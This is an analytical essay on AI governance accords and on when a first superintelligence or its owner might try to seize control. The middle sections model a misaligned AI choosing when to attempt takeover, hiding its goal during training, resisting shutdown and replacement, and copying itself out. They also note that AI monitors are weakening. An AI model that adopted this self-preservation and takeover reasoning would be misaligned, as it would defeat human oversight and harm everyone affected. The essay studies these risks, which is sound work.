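On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

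The Accord creates no new legal requirements, though it mentions that laws might follow. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and self-policing. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished. The outside audit could become a useful check, but it would test whether a company's safety controls work, not whether the company has slowed down. No Chinese developer signed the Accord.

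Under a separate plan, the United States and China would report AI incidents to each other over a hotline. The White House announced steps to set it up in September, during a state visit, and Amodei applauds them in a footnote to his November essay. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it would not limit what either country builds.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. As The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the declaration promises shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". It sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

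On 30 November, the day Amodei published his second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a proposal that came closer to restraining the race. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) describes a plan for laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

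Any such limit needs a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought that limiting perplexity would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. A model can get much better at hacking or research that way without getting better at predicting text, so a laboratory could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

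The exchange is encouraging because the two leading companies are arguing in public about how to measure a limit. But they still have no agreed measure, inspector or penalty. Each company can also learn more from the published figures about how close the other is, and Armstrong and colleagues found that such knowledge can increase risk if no agreement follows.

### A choice or a cheap promise

Anthropic's six-week delay is evidence against the strongest claim, that even a short delay means permanent defeat. A company level with its main competitor would hardly have accepted a delay if that were true. But some restraint is normal even in a race. In the version of the model in *Racing to the Precipice* where everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader gives up some speed for safety and still wins. American companies have led Chinese ones by about seven months on average, so a six-week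 delay may be a precaution that a leader can take while still racing.

The proposals for joint limits are harder to interpret. A company might make such an offer because it wants a mutual slowdown but is afraid to slow down alone, because it expects nobody to accept, or because it wants to avoid stricter laws. An offer that takes effect only when competitors agree requires very little of a company until they do. The difference between Anthropic's 14 days and Amodei's recommended 60 to 90 suggests that competition still limits what a company will do alone, even when its chief executive is publicly asking for a slowdown.

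A government can also get companies out of their race by imposing the same waiting period on every laboratory in its territory, so that none falls behind the others by complying. No one can impose a wait on the United States and China, which would have to check and enforce any agreement themselves, and Trump has rejected international supervision. So far the two governments have planned a way to tell each other about accidents, but neither has slowed down.

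January will be a better test of Anthropic's motives. If OpenAI or Google releases a clearly stronger model before then, and Anthropic still waits until its safety work is finished, it will have accepted a disadvantage that a company merely protecting its lead would avoid.

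## Whether the first system would act before it was ready

The first superintelligence, or its owner, would have to decide whether to try to take control of the world as soon as it could or wait. Anthropic's six-week delay involved a similar choice, with much less at stake.

### Three kinds of unreadiness

A system can be unready because it isn't capable enough to succeed, because it isn't aligned, or because the world has no institutions to direct it or accept its authority.

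If the system acts before it is capable enough, it fails. It might destroy most of a rival's nuclear weapons but miss a submarine, which could then destroy several cities. Or its developer might catch it copying itself to outside computers, which might persuade governments to adopt controls they had been refusing. Unless the failure started a nuclear war, people would probably get another chance.

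If the system is capable but misaligned, it succeeds, and the world gets a coordinator with goals nobody chose, probably permanently. Rendall and colleagues point out that such a system needn't be conscious to be dangerous. It would have a strong incentive to stop people from switching it off, because being switched off would thwart almost any aim it had. It might spread copies of itself through the internet or persuade people to leave it running.

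If the system is capable and aligned but the institutions are missing, it carries out its owner's plans, which nobody else has agreed to. Other countries may fight it, or obey only while it is watching. A few people would also be making hurried decisions that later generations might be unable to reverse.

A misaligned system would wait to become more capable, but it has no reason to wait until someone corrects its goals. Its owner wants it to be aligned but may not care whether foreigners accept how it governs. Suppose the system has an 80 per cent chance of taking control, a 50 per cent chance of being aligned with its owner and, if it does both, a 50 per cent chance of governing in a way that other people can accept. The chance of success would then be 80 per cent by a misaligned system's standard, 40 per cent by the owner's and 20 per cent by everyone else's. The party that decides when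 to act may therefore consider itself ready long before the rest of the world would.

### When waiting pays

Let P be the chance that an attempt succeeds, growing by a fraction g each month. Let h be the monthly rate at which the system or its owner may lose its position to a rival or a replacement. The chance of still being in position after t months is e^(−ht), so a plan to act then succeeds with probability P(t) × e^(−ht). Waiting therefore raises the chance of success while g is greater than h and lowers it when g is smaller.

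*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) derives this rule for humanity as a whole, with h as the risk of extinction from causes other than AI. The rule applies equally well to a leader who fears being overtaken.

Suppose an attempt has a 40 per cent chance of success, P, which is rising by 4 percentage points a month. The proportional growth rate, g, is then 10 per cent a month. If h, the monthly risk of losing the opportunity to act, is 15 per cent, waiting a month raises P to 44 per cent but leaves only an 85 per cent chance of being able to try, so the overall chance of success falls to about 37 per cent. The system or its owner does better by acting at once, even though the attempt will probably fail. If h were 5 per cent, it would do best to wait ten months, until P reached 80 per cent and g had fallen to 5 per cent. Allowing for the risk of losing the opportunity during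 those months, its overall chance of success would be nearly 50 per cent.

The example assumes that a failed attempt is no worse than losing the position without trying. Suppose instead that success is worth 1, losing the position is worth 0 and a failed attempt is worth −0.5. Acting now is then worth 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, and each month of waiting adds 0.06. Even with h at 15 per cent, it is best to wait about five months, until the chance of success reaches 60 per cent. If failure is worth −1, acting now is worth −0.2, which is worse than never trying. A government that risks nuclear retaliation faces this kind of loss. An AI that expects its developer to delete it whether it fails or is replaced has much less to lose by trying.

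Waiting is also more attractive if the AI would still get some of what it wants after losing its position. If a successor with similar goals, or a deal with the developer, would give it a fifth of what it wants, waiting a month in the first example is worth 0.374 + 0.03 = 0.404, slightly more than acting. A participant in the discussion of *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* doubts that such an AI would value its peaceful alternatives at much above zero. This participant expects the AI's values to have almost nothing in common with ours, and doubts that people could successfully commit to sharing the future with it.

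The rule also accounts for only the next moment. If an upgrade due in three months would raise the chance of success to 90 per cent, waiting for it gives an overall chance of about 55 per cent even with h at 15 per cent.

In Binder's example, a government acting in its own interest would accept a much higher risk from deploying a superintelligence than would be best for humanity. If that risk falls by about 10 per cent a year and humanity faces a 0.1 per cent annual risk of extinction from other causes, humanity should wait until the deployment risk is about 1 per cent. By the same formula, a government that saw a 1 per cent annual risk of its own destruction would deploy at about 9 per cent. Binder concludes that publishing a safety technique could do harm. If it cut the risk from 12 to 8 per cent, that government would deploy its system immediately instead of waiting for something safer.

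### An AI that expects to be replaced

An AI's own developer may be a bigger threat to its position than any rival. *Can the AI afford to wait*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a model that hides its real goal during training. More training might accidentally change that goal, or the company might drop the model because a better one has appeared or the board has fired the chief executive. The model would weigh the "goal decay" it expected while it waited against its growing chance of success. The first AI to make a serious attempt might therefore still be worse than people at many tasks, which would give people a better chance of stopping it.

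The model would have no need to hurry if it learned to protect its goal from training before it became able to take over. Nobody knows which would come first. One commenter added that early systems may not be very rational about timing, so some would act too soon and others would wait too long. Another doubted that takeover would be the obvious plan for a system weaker than the rest of the world combined, since it could admit that its values differed from ours and pursue them openly. The post's author largely agreed, and said that takeover is much less interesting when it isn't likely to succeed.

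Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, mathematically models an AI's choice between obeying and taking control. In the main example, an AI earns 1 unit of reward per step, values each step at 99 per cent of the one before, and has a 1 per cent chance of being shut down at every step. Obedience is worth 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50 units. Taking control ends the danger of shutdown and is worth 99 units minus any losses from the fight, so the AI gains unless those losses exceed about 49. If it acts at all, it acts immediately, because delay only adds risk. An AI that valued each step at 90 per cent of the one before would not act even if the fight involved no losses.

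Saklakov assumes that every takeover succeeds, which removes the main reason to wait. If a failed attempt led to shutdown, the far-sighted AI would need about a 51 per cent chance of success to make an attempt worthwhile, even with no other downsides. Saklakov also argues that people who knew the AI would gain from a fight should shut it down first, so there would be no stable peace. An aligned AI would be worse off if it fought, which makes coexistence possible, but people would need a way to verify that it was aligned.

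AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) states that alignment is still not solved. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July and an incident during AISI's own testing had already shown this. A common safeguard is to have one model read another's actions and written reasoning and block anything harmful. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. A clumsy early takeover attempt would be a useful warning only if somebody noticed it.

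### The AI Nanny

Some writers propose first building a limited coordinator to delay full superintelligence. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel calls this an "AI Nanny". *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes a system somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a great many robots. It would stop people from developing technologies that threatened its mission, help end disease and scarcity, and hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Strong inhibitions would keep it from changing its goals, rapidly increasing its intelligence, or doing anything a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. The later paper *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) also considers a Nanny that would prevent superintelligence forever.

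Goertzel thinks that nobody can halt technological progress, and that this progress will let small groups do more and more damage while people become less able to monitor them. He considers a permanent ban on new technology undesirable. He also expects a Nanny to be much easier to build than an AI that would reliably bring about a good future while improving itself without limit.

*Nanny AI* reports an objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that making a Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a friendly superintelligence. Goertzel answers a similar complaint by saying that the hardest problem is keeping an AI's goals intact while it radically rewrites itself, which a Nanny would not do. That is a fair reply about one problem, but somebody would still have to give the Nanny the right goals. Goertzel suggests that it might be as far above people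 as people are above apes, so its makers would have trouble checking its work. If they got a goal slightly wrong, its inhibition against changing goals would preserve the error. He wants the Nanny to listen when thoughtful people tell it that it has misunderstood its goals, but he concedes that it might misunderstand that instruction too.

From the start, the Nanny would also need enough power to overrule every government. Goertzel thinks either one party could install it without asking permission, or the major governments could install it by cooperating much more closely than they do now. The first way would impose a coordinator on a world that hadn't accepted it. The second would require much of the coordination that the Nanny is supposed to provide, though governments might find it easier to agree once than to keep cooperating for centuries. It is also unclear who could remove the Nanny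 after 200 years if it didn't give up power.

### Pivotal acts

An AI might instead do a single job and then stop. Yudkowsky calls an action a "pivotal act" if it would keep anyone else from destroying the world with a misaligned superintelligence. His usual example, repeated in *AGI Ruin* (2022), is destroying all GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. He uses it to show roughly how much power a pivotal act would take and doesn't recommend it as a plan. An AI that did one narrow job would need less complete alignment than one that governed people for two centuries, so its makers might be ready to use it sooner.

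*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that the first groups to control AGI will probably attempt a pivotal act, even if their systems obey orders. If they hold back, AGI will spread, and any of its new owners could hide, improve its system and attack. The post treats this as a one-time prisoner's dilemma, because whoever attacks first will probably win.

The post also says that if takeoff is fairly slow, preventing others from developing AGI would be "risky or bloody". Destroying other countries' chips would mean attacking nuclear powers, so a failed attempt could be far worse than losing the lead. By the reasoning in the earlier example, a group that cared about its own country should then wait for much better odds or not try at all. But a group that feared a rival's first strike would have more reason to act early, because losing the lead would seem almost as bad as a failed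 attack.

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, the researcher Andrew Critch (2022) objects that a company's plan to shut down other developers by force does harm long before anyone carries it out, because it gives those developers good reason to distrust the company and to hurry. Such a company could expect reactions like Amadori's. He tells anyone who hopes to set up a "good" singleton, "I will fight to prevent you from succeeding", because he trusts no single person or company with that much power.

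Unilateral action also leaves the decision to whoever is most confident. Suppose five groups could each carry out a pivotal act that would be a disaster, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to act. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one acts is 41 per cent. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), by Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, describes this problem. Requiring three of the five to agree would cut the chance to under 1 per cent, but it would also make it harder to act when action was right.

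### Problems that come too early

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues against leaving every remaining problem, including how to govern the world, to the first superintelligence, even if it were aligned. The paper accepts that this would work for some problems. But it argues that others will arrive before an aligned superintelligence does, and that some have solutions people must put in place beforehand, such as an agreement to share power or a reform of slow institutions.

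Timing matters for an agreement to share power. While two countries each have an even chance of building superintelligence first, both may gain from a promise that the winner will share control. Once one has won, the other has nothing to offer in return. Nobody can safely leave the terms to the superintelligence, because its owner could decide what it was trying to achieve. By contrast, a cancer treatment could still be developed after a delay, although people would die in the meantime, and a good answer depends much less on who asks.

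MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the pace of change by imagining the century after 1925 squeezed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that a decision within a day would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". People and institutions would not speed up to match, so the decade would feel as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day while technology advanced as usual.

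Mistakes made in that period might last. A country or company with a temporary lead could buy up rare minerals and the best sites for power stations, or file huge numbers of patents, before others understood their value. AI could also enforce treaties that remained binding after both sides regretted them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want governments to start preparing now. They suggest spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, removing rules that needlessly keep governments from using advanced AI, and beginning work on laws for space and for AI systems that may deserve rights. They also suggest developing AI tools for negotiation and decision-making. These measures would help even if the eventual leader refused to wait, because they would already be in place. They would help much less if takeoff came too soon for anyone to adopt them.

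### Bostrom on the best time to launch

Arguments for waiting usually assume that the only drawback of delay is the danger of being overtaken. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day, many of whom superintelligence might have saved. He compares launching it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. In this paper, he considers only the interests of people already alive.

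In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 more years to live without superintelligence. With it, they would have 1,400, because medicine could keep their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it immediately kills everyone with probability x, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when x is below about 97 per cent. This compares launching now with never launching, so it doesn't show that anyone should accept such a risk if waiting could reduce it.

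Bostrom's next model allows for waiting. Let p₀ be the risk today, r the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the annual death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). The best time to launch is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately if this comes out negative. The formula gives these delays:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
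|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 0.6 years |
| 20% | None | 0.7 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting is usually pointless if safety progress is very slow, and it doesn't need to last long if progress is very fast. Valuing distant years less, or caring less about each extra year in an already long life, generally lengthens the delay. Expecting life after superintelligence to be much better shortens it.

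Bostrom adds that researchers will probably learn most about safety once they have the actual system to test. In many versions of this model, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would rather the leading developer used up its lead in a voluntary pause than have a government impose a ban, which might become permanent, push work into secret programmes or need a totalitarian system to enforce it. But he notes that current leads are too short to allow much of a pause. He thinks the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors, if they were equally advanced.

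In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly favouring a rush and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic accepted the arithmetic but said it assumed away almost all the moral and practical problems, and expected people to quote the paper as a general endorsement of acceleration. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend the paper's moral standpoint as the whole truth, but thought it useful to examine one part of a complicated ethical question at a time.

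The largest omission is future generations. Bostrom set aside a planned analysis of how to minimise existential risk, and in the introduction to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he says it might never get done. That analysis could reverse the result, since he argued in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make humanity's survival more likely. The result also depends on how much medicine can improve without superintelligence. Bostrom acknowledges that an effective treatment for ageing could justify waiting for decades.

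Even on Bostrom's assumptions, ordinary deaths don't explain why anyone would act within weeks. A death rate of 1 in 40 a year is about 0.2 per cent a month. With h that low, the leader in the earlier example would wait until it was almost certain to succeed, because its chance of success was rising by 4 percentage points a month. It acted at once only because it had a 15 per cent chance each month of losing its position. An agreement between rivals could reduce that danger much sooner than medicine could reduce the death rate.
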